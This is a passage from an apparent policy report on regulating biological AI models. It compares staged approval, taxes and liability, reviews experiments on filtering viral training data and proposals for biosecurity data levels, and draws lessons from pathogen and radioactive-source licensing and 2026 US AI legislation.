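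A tax on expected harm, which the developer pays in advance, works better in this example. The regulator charges $100 million, and the developer withholds the model however safe it thinks the model is. The difficulty comes when a developer can first try the algorithm on a limited number of people.

In the paper's model there are two periods. In the first, the developer can release the algorithm to everyone or to a small test group. The chance that a test group of a given size reveals something about the harm is:

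chance of learning = (test users / κ)^α

Here κ is the number of users that guarantees an answer, and α is between 0 and 1. A larger test reveals more but exposes society to more harm. In the second period, the regulator and the developer see the result, and the algorithm either goes on general release or comes off the market.

An optimistic developer expects good results and so overestimates what it will gain from a later release. It therefore wants too large a test, even if it pays for the expected harm in both periods. Let R be the developer's expected gain from later release divided by society's. As long as the test is smaller than κ, it is too large by a factor of:

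R^(1/(1 − α))

If R is 2 and α is 0.5, the factor is 4, so a test that should involve 1,000 people involves 4,000. The regulator could correct this by charging optimists more, but it would have to know who they are. If it asked, developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. Under a single rate based on the average developer, the most optimistic developers run tests that are too large and the least optimistic run tests that are too small.

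Staged approval avoids this problem. The regulator either permits full release or caps the test at the size best for society. After the test, it either permits full release or orders the developer to withdraw the algorithm. The regulator doesn't need to know how optimistic each developer is, because they all want a test at least as large as the cap.

This result depends on Guerreiro and colleagues' assumption that even the most pessimistic developer is no more worried than society. A cap could not make an unusually cautious developer run a larger test. The researchers also judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so a more optimistic developer is wrong by assumption. If regulators were too pessimistic, the same policy would keep useful models off the market. Virologists forecast the results of the laboratory trial poorly, which is a reason not to assume that official experts will always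 be right.

The paper's case against taxes is also narrower than its main conclusion suggests, because it applies only to ordinary taxes with a constant rate per user. In the second period, a tax reaches the best outcome because the regulator can take all the revenue from an algorithm it considers harmful. An appendix describes a tax that confiscates revenue unless the developer chooses exactly the right test size, which has the same effect as staged approval.

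Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) ranked the instruments differently in an earlier version of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They found that approval alone was not enough, and that compulsory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome. The 2026 version starts with an existing algorithm and adds the disagreement about risk. In the 2023 version, developers also chose how novel to make their algorithms, and approval at release still left them with reasons to create ones that were too risky. A licence that covered only release might therefore do too little to influence which biological models people build.

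### Staging when nobody can recall the model

Staged approval relies on being able to withdraw an algorithm, which is impossible once people have downloaded its weights. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case in which the future doesn't count in the decision. The best policy is then to permit a release if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm and forbid it otherwise.

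In that case, an upfront tax can work about as well as requiring approval, if the developer receives the full benefits of release. The developer compares its $20 million gain with a $100 million tax, so its own view of the risk hardly matters. For a one-off release of weights, disagreement about risk is therefore a strong argument against relying on liability but a weak one against an upfront tax.

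Staging can still help if the first stage comes before anyone outside the developer has the weights. Outsiders could use the model under supervision on the developer's servers, and the regulator could decide later whether to allow the weights to be published. Guerreiro and colleagues point to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of limiting access in order to learn about risks. Financial regulators do something similar with "sandboxes", in which firms try new products on a limited number of customers. Britain's financial regulator introduced them in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted them.

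A regulator would learn much less from a limited release about pandemic risk than about faulty financial products. If a thousand vetted biologists used a virology model for a year without incident, the regulator would still know little about what an attacker would do with it. The first stage would have to test directly whether the model can perform dangerous tasks. Guerreiro and colleagues mention this kind of red-teaming but leave it out of their formal model for simplicity.

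How much this helps depends on the quality of the test. Suppose one model in 100 is dangerous, a dangerous model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, every release is worth $20 million, and safe models always pass the test. An untested model then has an expected harm of $100 million, so nobody should release it.

| Dangerous models the test catches | Expected harm of a model that passes | Release worthwhile at $20 million? |
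|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | No |
| 70% | About $30 million | No |
| 90% | About $10 million | Yes |

The test has to catch about 80% of dangerous models before a pass justifies publication. If it catches fewer, the regulator should refuse even the models that pass, and the first stage will have achieved little. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why staging irreversible releases makes sense only if the tests are good.

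### Why Gans prefers taxes and liability

Gans (2024) views taxes much more favourably in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*. His model has two competing technologies, either of which may prove harmful. Scientists choose which to improve, and firms in different sectors choose which to use. Using a technology may reveal that it is harmful, and if no harm appears, people become more confident that it is safe.

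If the government commits in advance to a tax equal to expected harm, the tax leads firms to the best choice of technology. Under a particular assumption about how research effort turns into progress, it also leads scientists to the best choice of research, so the regulator does not need to direct the research itself.

Gans then considers governments that can tax a technology only once they know it is harmful, because taxing a suspected harm may be politically difficult. With that restriction, liability always does at least as well as the tax, the tax does at least as well as a ban on use, and a ban on research does worst. Under liability, firms take account of possible but unproven harms because they may have to pay for them later, whereas the restricted tax ignores those harms. Liability can therefore beat the restricted tax, but Gans does not show that it beats the full tax on expected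 harm.

A tax on biological catastrophe would fail if the government had to wait for proof of harm, because it could not charge anyone until after the first disaster.

The two papers differ partly because they describe different hazards:

| Assumption | Guerreiro and colleagues | Gans | A dangerous biological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about risk | Developers are more optimistic than the regulator | Everyone starts with the same probability | Even experts disagree widely |
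| Size of the harm | May be catastrophic | Less than the value of the technology after two improvements | May be thousands of times the model's value |
| How people learn | From a limited release | From ordinary use | Mostly from tests of capability |
| Withdrawal | Possible, except in a special case | Possible, because firms can switch | Impossible once the weights are public |

The difference in beliefs matters most for liability. In Gans's model, firms expect the same penalties as the regulator does, so the threat of a penalty has the right effect. A developer who thinks a disaster is 100 times less likely than the regulator does will take account of only a hundredth of the penalty the regulator expects. Gans cited the 2023 version of Guerreiro and colleagues' paper as finding that unlimited liability was best, so the two papers agreed on this before Guerreiro and colleagues added differing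 beliefs.

Because Gans's model limits the harm a technology can do, a harmful technology becomes worth using once it improves enough, and a ban throws away something valuable. This is plausible for a technology whose harm is moderate and whose benefits keep growing. But Gans acknowledges that the case for prohibition becomes stronger when the harm exceeds anything the technology could be worth. A $20 million model that is known to lead to a $10 trillion pandemic clearly fits that description, but if the model only might lead to one, the case for a ban also depends on the probability.

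Learning from use is also much slower for catastrophes. In Gans's model, if every sector uses a technology for one period and no harm appears, people know that it is safe. Suppose instead that a regulator thinks there is a 1% chance that a biological model is dangerous, and that a dangerous one would cause a pandemic with probability 1 in 1,000 each year. After a year without a pandemic, the regulator's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous falls only to 0.999%. The regulator would therefore learn almost nothing by waiting for evidence from use, though waiting is sensible in Gans's model.

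The assumptions of Guerreiro and colleagues are generally closer to reality for low-compute biological models, but neither their paper nor Gans's describes a malicious user who needs only one copy of a model. Gans's result is still useful because it shows that uncertainty about harm does not in itself rule out a tax, as long as the government can charge for expected harm in advance.

### A licensing body also has to judge the odds

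The objection that a release tax cannot work because nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe applies equally to licensing. An agency deciding whether to license a model worth $20 million that might cause a $10 trillion loss is in effect judging whether release would raise the probability of that loss by more than 1 in 500,000. The agency may never write the number down, but it cannot decide sensibly without some view of the probability and the loss.

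The tax may even require the government to know less than licensing would. A licensing agency has to weigh a model's benefits as well as its risks. Under a tax, the government estimates only the harm, and the developer decides whether the benefits are worth paying it for. Farquhar and colleagues make a similar point about research, where the benefits are the hardest part to estimate.

But a developer's willingness to pay is a poor guide to a model's benefits when the developer gives the model away. Suppose a university builds a model that would bring $200 million of benefits to medicine and plans to publish it free. A $100 million tax would force the university to withhold the model, even though society would expect a net gain of $100 million from publication. A drug company with a less useful model might pay the tax and proceed. A licensing agency could approve the university's model and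 refuse the company's. Larger research grants could also solve the problem, but the funder would have to judge the benefits, as a licensing agency does.

Farquhar and colleagues prefer explicit estimates, even very uncertain ones, because they let people see where they disagree and make them less likely to misjudge small probabilities. A licensing agency could follow this advice without charging anyone. If it approved a model worth $20 million after estimating that the model added a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, outsiders could work out that it had put the harm from a catastrophe at no more than $2 trillion, and could ask why.

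## Experiments: what withholding hazardous training data does

An agency that licenses model releases judges models after developers have built them. A government could act earlier by limiting who can obtain the data needed to train a dangerous model. Whether this would help depends on how much of a model's ability comes from particular data. Developers have tested this by leaving data on viruses out of training and measuring what the models could do.

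### Why data may be the scarcest input

A specialised model needs compute, code and data. Its developer can rent the compute for thousands of dollars and download much of the code for free. Many protein and genome sequences are also free, but a sequence only lists the building blocks of a protein or genome. To find out what a mutation does, for example whether antibodies still recognise the changed protein, scientists usually need laboratory measurements, which researchers call functional data.

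Functional data takes money, equipment and skill to produce. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a post about a report from the US National Academies, notes that good biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that, because compute and code are now easy to get, controls on data may be among the most effective ways to limit dangerous biological models. More than 100 researchers endorsed such controls at a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference on the safety of genetic engineering.

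Suppose that producing a useful set of functional data costs $2 million (an invented figure) and that training a model on it costs $17,000, as in the earlier example. Doubling the price of compute raises the total cost by less than 1%. If the laboratory that produced the data publishes it, the cost for everyone else falls by more than 99%. So the decision to publish affects the total cost far more than the price of compute does.

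### ESM3 and Evo 2

ESM3's developers trained a small version, ESM3-open, for public release. According to EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, they removed data related to viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. They took out about 10.6 million of the billions of sequences in the training set. They also removed about 14% of the keywords that users can enter to request a protein with a particular function.

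To measure the effect, the developers trained a second version with the same compute but no filter. Both versions predicted the effects of mutations in 217 published sets of laboratory measurements, 28 of which covered viral proteins. The score was a rank correlation, which is 1 if a model puts the mutations in the right order and about 0 if its order is no better than chance. The filter lowered the average score from 0.28 to 0.17 on viral proteins, but only from 0.46 to 0.45 on other proteins.

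A score of 0.17 is about what scientists get from a standard table of how readily one amino acid replaces another, which contains no information about the specific protein. But the unfiltered version was not good at the task either. Its rank correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the true ranking, and an older statistical method did better.

The filter had much less effect on predictions of viral protein shapes, whose accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. All proteins fold according to the same physics, so a model can probably learn much about the shapes of viral proteins from other proteins. Withholding data may therefore weaken some abilities a lot and others hardly at all.

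The developers of Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants) from its training data. As described earlier, the model had little skill with proteins from human viruses. When users asked it for human virus sequences, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*. *The time window before biological AI spreads* attributes the weak results on human viruses to the missing data. This is probably right, but the size of the effect is uncertain without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

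### The same compute with different data

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) ran a more informative test in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained protein models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, all based on the ESM-2 design. At each size, they trained one model on the full dataset and others on versions without some or all of the viral proteins. Models of the same size trained for the same number of steps, so they used the same compute. A compute tax would therefore have been the same for a model trained with viral data as for one trained without it.

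With the full dataset, larger models were much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The rank correlation was 0.196 higher for the largest model than for the smallest, but only 0.071 higher when viral proteins were withheld from the training data. The largest model had 375 times as many parameters and trained on the same amount of data, so it used about 375 times as much compute. Withholding viral proteins therefore cancelled nearly two-thirds of the improvement from the extra compute. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 31 sets of viral measurements, and the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 87%. On other proteins, the improvement was about 0.23 whether or not viral proteins were withheld.

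Maiwald and colleagues also tested whether the models' internal representations showed which parts of a folded protein touch each other. Withholding viral proteins lowered the largest model's accuracy on viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points and slightly raised its accuracy on other proteins.

The effect varied widely between viruses. Most of it came from retroviruses (the family that includes HIV), which the unfiltered models had predicted best. For the family that includes influenza, the mutation scores hardly changed. This may be partly because ESM-2 models are weak on viral proteins in general, and a filter cannot remove an ability the unfiltered model lacks. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and tested only one model design, so other protein models might respond differently.

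They then compared narrow and broad filters, using models with 650 million parameters. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the training sequences. The broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, or 4.8%. The broadest filter removed about 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but increased the model's errors on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much. Filters that removed some viral families mostly left performance on the others intact. A government could therefore restrict data on a few families without making models much worse for other uses, but the restriction would do little to reduce their performance on a dangerous family that officials had left off the list.

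Later training on the missing data can restore much of the lost ability, so Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it may also be necessary to control access to the models or the data. Developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing a model's weights, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). That justification is much stronger if others cannot easily get the data the developer left out.

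### From test scores to risk

These experiments are good evidence that training data strongly affects what a biological model can do, even when compute stays the same. They do not measure how much withholding the data reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Maiwald and colleagues point out that no benchmark yet connects scores like theirs to biological risk.

Nobody knows how accurate a model's predictions would have to be to help someone cause harm, so the same fall in the score could matter a great deal or not at all. If a dangerous project needed a rank correlation of 0.6, both versions of ESM3-open would be useless for it and the filter would not have changed the risk, but if the project needed only 0.2, the filter might have prevented it.

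The tests also cover only an early part of the work of making a hazardous organism. Chan and colleagues distinguish between predicting a protein's function, designing a working protein, producing a genome and constructing a viable organism. Giving that organism hazardous properties is a further step.

Finally, the experiments show what happens to one developer's model when that developer withholds hazardous data from it. Few developers filter their data, so an attacker might use a different model. To reduce the risk by much, a government would have to keep the data from nearly everyone who might misuse it.

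### The Biosecurity Data Levels

In February 2026 Bloomfield and colleagues proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which classify data by the abilities it would probably give a model trained on it. The names are modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are otherwise unrelated.

| Level | Data it covers | Who could use it | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | Anyone | None, or optional monitoring |
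| BDL-1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users with managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual activity |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range, for viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with a verified identity | Physical security keys, hidden marks that identify leaked copies |
| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for viruses likely to infect humans | Users with approval for a particular purpose | A secure research environment |
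| BDL-4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than natural ones | Users who have passed screening in advance | A secure environment with further tracking |

The levels are preliminary, and Bloomfield and colleagues want experiments to check which data gives models these abilities. A regulator would also need rules precise enough for a laboratory to apply. In an interview with Lawfare, Bloomfield discussed the challenge of classifying data by capability instead of by pathogen. A list of pathogens is easier to use but can miss a dangerous ability in a virus not on it.

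At the top two levels, the data would stay in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where researchers can analyse data but not copy it. A scientist sends code to the system, the code runs there, and only results that pass a check can leave. Health researchers already work this way with patient records, for example through OpenSAFELY in England. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) describes a similar system in All of Us, an American health research programme with more than 750,000 participants. Anyone who accepts an online agreement can see the programme's aggregate data. To analyse individual records, researchers need a verified institution, ethics training and a signed agreement, and they cannot download them.

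One leak may be enough to defeat the policy, so it helps to keep the data in one place. As an invented example, suppose 50 approved laboratories each hold a copy of a dataset, and each has a 0.2% chance a year of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak over ten years is then about 63%. If a secure environment cuts each laboratory's annual chance to 0.02%, the ten-year chance falls to about 10%.

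Training AI models in such an environment is harder than analysing health records. A model can memorise parts of its training data, so its weights might carry hazardous data out of the system. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore bar researchers from exporting the raw weights of models trained on highly hazardous data. This rule about data would also restrict which models people could publish. The environment would also need large-scale secure computing. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that Congress pay to build a shared platform so that small laboratories can afford to comply.

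The legal controls would cover only newly created data. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, and scientists would classify their data before starting to collect it. A committee would review each classification by a fixed deadline, and scientists could appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues included the deadlines and appeals because committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to answer requests for human genetic data. The rules would also bind private companies, whereas many earlier American research rules applied only to institutions with government grants.

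### Responses during 2026

Later proposals in 2026 took up parts of this approach. In May, Judd called for a single federal system for biological data that would keep most data open and place a small sensitive part in tiers with stricter access. The sensitive part would include sequences from the most dangerous pathogens, because current American rules control who may possess those pathogens but not who may read their genomes. The plan builds on a congressional commission's 2025 recommendation for a "Web of Biological Data", which no legislation had yet implemented.

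In *Deterrence by Resilience* (August 2026), Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues recommended classifying biological data by risk, arguing that fixed lists miss new threats. They also want Congress to let a federal regulator cover models below the usual compute thresholds if they were trained on biological data. Training data would then help determine which models were regulated, even if the data was freely available.

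Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe two measures in the European Commission's draft Biotech Act, from December 2025. Suppliers of risky products, such as certain synthetic DNA, would have to check their customers, and an advisory group would monitor biological AI models and warn about any that seemed dangerous. Neither measure would limit who may train a model on hazardous data.

### A limit on data compared with a tax on it

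Controlling access to data is a quantity instrument applied to an input, and it applies before a model is trained. Like a cap on compute, it does not directly limit what models can do, but the experiments suggest that training on data about dangerous viruses predicts hazardous abilities much better than compute does.

A government could instead tax the use of the same data. Like a tax on releasing virology models, this would largely address the objection about the tax base but not the objection about prices, since anyone who paid could have the data.

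Suppose three applicants want a hazardous dataset and the tax is $1 million:

| Applicant | Most it would pay | Result under the tax | Result under controlled access |
|---|---|---|---|
| University vaccine group | $200,000 | Goes without the data | Approved |
| Drug company | $5 million | Pays and takes a copy | Approved for supervised use |
| Wealthy group that plans an attack | $5 million | Pays and takes a copy | Refused, if reviewers discover its purpose |

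The tax excludes the vaccine group but not the group planning an attack. Raising it to $6 million would exclude all three groups. No single rate would admit the first two and exclude the third, but reviewers can at least try to. If they let the attackers in by mistake, a secure environment still limits what the attackers can take away.

Data is also easy to copy. A buyer who has paid the tax could pass the files to others who pay nothing, and officials would have trouble tracing the copies. The government would also need a unit to tax, such as the number of records or downloads. Neither measures danger well, because a small set of functional measurements may be more hazardous than millions of plain sequences.

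The tax has the advantages that officials would not have to judge each applicant and would learn from the payments how much researchers value the data. A government could also get some of this information by charging fees to users who have already passed review. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that such fees could help pay to run the secure environments.

### Where controlling data would do little

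The most obvious limit is that much of the data is already public. Judd notes that many sequences from the most dangerous pathogens are in GenBank, a free American database. Laboratories around the world have copies, so a new restriction could not withdraw them. This is why Bloomfield and colleagues concentrate on new data, and it means that their policy would start slowly. If the total amount of relevant data doubles every T years, the share created after the rules begin is:

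share after t years = 1 − 2^(−t/T)

If the amount of data doubles every three years, which is only an assumption, the rules would cover half of it after three years and seven-eighths after nine. Even then, a model might learn some dangerous abilities from the older data alone.

Models may also learn which variants are dangerous from sequences alone. The Data Levels place the strictest controls on functional data, on the assumption that this does not happen. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict, without functional data, how well viruses function, and that the levels would need revision if models can generalise well from sequences. The results from Maiwald and colleagues are only partly reassuring. Their models learned little about one viral family from others, but those with the full dataset learned to predict mutation effects from sequences alone.

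Synthetic data, which comes from a model rather than from laboratory measurements, might also weaken the controls. ESM3-open's developers used it to enlarge their training set from 2.78 billion natural proteins to 3.15 billion sequences. It is probably of limited use for hazardous traits, because a model that cannot predict a trait cannot generate reliable data about it. Cheaper experiments could be a bigger problem. Chan and colleagues describe systems in which a model proposes protein designs, automated equipment makes and tests them, and the results improve the model. If such systems become common, functional data will be less scarce and harder to control at its source.

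Other countries would have to cooperate. War on the Rocks reports that China regularly imports data from American public databases. An American restriction on new data would keep the restricted data out of those imports, but Chinese laboratories could produce their own, and a dataset published in any country would soon be available everywhere. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the system can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge what a model can do, since they may not know what data a government or company used to train it.

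Controls could also slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), an otherwise favorable post about the Data Levels from the University of Virginia, considers how they would have applied in early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10. Within weeks, laboratories were studying how it attaches to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using the results to design vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that research would probably have counted as BDL-3 or BDL-4.

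*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), a companion article in *Science*, suggests that expert panels could lift restrictions during an outbreak. But in January 2020 nobody knew that a pandemic was coming, and a panel might not yet have met. The focus on new data makes this harder, because all data on a new virus is new. One solution would be to leave data on any newly discovered human virus open for a fixed period unless a panel restricted it. That would avoid delays to vaccines, but it would release some of the data that the top levels are meant to protect.

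Some fields may have no comparable dataset to control. In chemistry, drug developers need toxicity data to avoid harming patients, but the same data can help a model find poisons, as with the drug-discovery model described earlier that researchers turned towards toxic molecules. Restricting this data would make medicines less safe, and much of it is already public. The digital harms that Puri studied are even less like the virus case, because a model can learn to imitate voices from ordinary recordings of speech.

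## The record of licensing dangerous materials and models

A government can require a license to train or publish certain kinds of models, even in fields that have no dangerous dataset to restrict. Governments have licensed dangerous pathogens and radioactive materials in this way for decades. Small institutions have good reasons to hold these materials, as they do biological models, but the materials could do great harm if misused.

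### How a pathogen licence works

In 1995 an Ohio man, Larry Wayne Harris, ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial supplier. Prosecutors could charge him only with fraud, because American law did not forbid private individuals from owning the bacteria. Congress responded in 1996 with rules on shipping the most dangerous pathogens, and extended them to possession and use after the anthrax letters of 2001. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture now run these controls as the Federal Select Agent Program. It covers about 60 pathogens and toxins, including anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus, and a little over 200 organisations are registered with it.

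A laboratory must register before it acquires any of these agents. It names an official responsible for compliance and lists the agents, the rooms, the planned work and everyone who will have access. The FBI checks each person's records, and the law bars certain groups from access, such as people convicted of serious crimes. Inspectors visit to examine the containment equipment, inventory, and plans for security and accidents.

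A registration lasts up to three years. The laboratory needs approval each time it transfers an agent to another laboratory, and it must report any theft, loss or release immediately. It also needs separate permission for some experiments, such as making a pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. Since 2012, laboratories with the most dangerous agents have also had to assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access, and monitor them afterwards.

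After a breach, the agencies can demand corrections or suspend or revoke the registration. The 2002 law set fines of up to $500,000 for an organisation, since raised for inflation. Unregistered possession can bring a prison sentence. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis from a select agent, and the university did not report it until the following year. The CDC suspended the university's work with select agents, and in 2008 the university paid $1 million to settle.

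The program exempts small amounts of toxins and sets each limit according to the toxin's potency. A researcher can hold up to 1 milligram of botulinum toxin without registering, but up to 1,000 milligrams of ricin. A single limit for every toxin would be too loose for botulinum or needlessly strict for ricin. Similarly, a single compute threshold does not suit both virology models and chatbots well.

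### What the rules cost research

The best-known study of the burden these rules place on research is *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*, by Dias and co-authors (2010). They compared published research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the rules tightened in 2002. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules do not cover, as a control.

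Research on both select agents grew after 2002, with more papers and more authors, and did not become concentrated in a few gatekeeper institutions, as many had feared it would. But Dias and co-authors estimated that grant dollars per paper rose roughly two- to fivefold. Authors also left the field faster than before, which did not happen in research on *Klebsiella*.

The rules probably caused only part of the rise in cost. After the anthrax letters, the government greatly increased spending on biodefence, and much of the money went to building laboratories and training newcomers, neither of which produces many papers at first. If funding rises tenfold and output only threefold, papers per dollar fall by 70% even without any new rule. *Klebsiella* research, the control, had no comparable surge in funding, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the funding.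 The two- to fivefold figure is therefore better read as an upper estimate of the rules' cost.

### What auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has found serious weaknesses. Its 2016 report on high-containment laboratories examined inactivation, which means killing a pathogen so that other laboratories can study it safely. Over 12 years, staff at the army's Dugway Proving Ground had sent almost 200 laboratories live anthrax that they believed was dead. The Select Agent Program knew of ten cases of failed inactivation between 2003 and 2015, and the GAO found 11 more.

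A second GAO report, in 2017, criticised the program's structure. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture both run laboratories that the program oversees, so the inspectors are not fully independent. The program also had no good way to direct inspections towards the riskiest work. Laboratory staff complained that inspectors spent too long counting vials, which does little to detect theft because a thief can take a trace of bacteria and grow more.

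A register also omits anything that nobody declares. In 2014, workers clearing a storeroom on the National Institutes of Health campus found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s, even though an international agreement allows only two laboratories to hold it.

The anthrax letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked with anthrax at an army laboratory, had sent them. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the case. In 2011, a National Research Council panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, a licensing system would probably have approved the person responsible for the worst biological attack in recent American history. The suitability checks added in 2012 address this danger, but they depend on colleagues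 noticing and reporting warning signs.

The same problem would arise with AI models. Chan and colleagues warn that insiders can bypass identity checks and monitoring, making a model's built-in safeguards less effective. An employee of a licensed developer could copy a restricted model's weights, and the copy, unlike a stolen pathogen, would not need a laboratory to maintain it.

### Radioactive sources

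Hospitals use radioactive sources to treat cancer, and builders use them to inspect welds, but someone could also use one in a "dirty bomb" that spreads contamination. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or a state agency licenses them. The security rules follow categories from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which ranks a source by a simple ratio:

danger ratio = activity of the source / D

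D is the activity at which an isotope could severely injure someone if nobody controlled it. It is 0.1 terabecquerels (a measure of how many atoms decay each second) for caesium-137 and 0.03 for cobalt-60. Strict security begins at 10 times D, which is 1 terabecquerel for caesium-137 and 0.3 for cobalt-60. Licensees who hold at least that much must check the backgrounds of people with access, detect intruders and plan a response with the local police.

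GAO investigators have repeatedly tested whether licensing stops fraud. In 2007 they obtained a real licence for a company that existed only on paper, within 28 days and without a visit from an inspector. They then altered the licence so that they could order more material. Regulators tightened their checks. When the GAO tried again with three fake companies, in an investigation published in 2016, officials stopped two of them. In 2022 the GAO reported that its investigators had used forged licences to buy material from two suppliers.

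The forgeries worked because the sellers did not check them with the regulator. A licence for AI models would have the same weakness if websites that host models accepted a developer's word that it was licensed. The tests also show that a government can audit a licensing system without waiting for a disaster.

### What decades without a catastrophe can show

No select agent from an American laboratory has caused a mass-casualty event since the current rules began in 2003. This is weak evidence that the rules work, because such events would be rare even without them. If the true risk were 12% a year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 23 years, so the record can rule out only very high risks.

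The record is even weaker evidence of what the program has prevented. Suppose the yearly risk would be 0.3% without the program and 0.03% with it. The chance of 23 quiet years is then about 93% without the program and 99% with it. Someone who started out 50% confident that the program cut the risk tenfold, and 50% confident that it was useless, should now be about 52% confident that it cut the risk tenfold.

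Smaller incidents are more informative because there are more of them. Henkel, Miller and Weyant (2012), in *Monitoring Select Agent Theft, Loss and Release Reports in the United States*, reviewed 727 reports that the CDC received between 2004 and 2010. The CDC confirmed no thefts and one loss, which happened in transit. Eleven laboratory workers became infected, but none died or infected anyone else. These results are reassuring about accidents but less so about theft, because an inventory might never reveal that an insider took a small sample.

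### American controls on AI releases in 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for developers of leading AI models to give the government access up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice, and the Center for American Progress reports that experts across the political spectrum agree.

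The government acted because Anthropic's Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities, not because its training exceeded a set number of FLOP. It could in principle act against a small biological model for a similar reason, since export controls can cover a technology regardless of the compute used to create it. But American export rules generally do not apply to published software, so officials would have to learn of the model before its release. Most developers of such models are university groups with no regular contact with the Commerce Department. The voluntary framework is also unlikely to help. It is meant for the leading models, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of how it works.

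Three major proposals in Congress would put controls on a firmer legal basis. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows most clearly how a small model can escape. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it, and its text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines catastrophic risk partly as help with a biological or chemical weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Yet a specialised virology model would fall outside the bill for several separate reasons:

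- The bill covers only "foundation models", which developers train on broad data and design for general use.
- It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.
- The duty to publish a safety framework and undergo yearly audits applies only to developers that, over three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- Assessments by outside verifiers apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending.

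The regulator could not correct this later, because the bill lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though it requires them to set thresholds that capture the models that present catastrophic risk. A power to suspend models that pose an "imminent catastrophic risk" would not help either, because the bill defines that risk in terms of frontier models. Defying an emergency order carries penalties of up to $10 million and ten years in prison, according to PolicyRisk, but a small developer would never receive such an order.

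Two exclusions in the House text could even weaken control of large models that work with small ones. The text does not count risk from information already publicly available from a source other than a foundation model, and a published specialised model might qualify as one. It also excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software, unless the frontier model materially contributed. If an AI agent used an open virology tool, the agent's developer could argue that the tool had done the dangerous part.

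The bill's scope is deliberately narrow. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said it focuses on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have exempted small firms more completely. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue was above $50 million, whereas state laws apply a revenue test only to the additional duties of large developers.

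The July bill would also license the organisations that check models rather than the models themselves. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), who co-sponsored the bill, a new under secretary of commerce would license and oversee these verifiers. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte. Hashim and colleagues describe the revision as the least prescriptive of the three current proposals, with no binding federal safety standards.

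Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the Select Agent Program. Hashim and colleagues explain that it would create a full licensing regime, in which developers of advanced models would need approval before release and independent organisations would do the checking.

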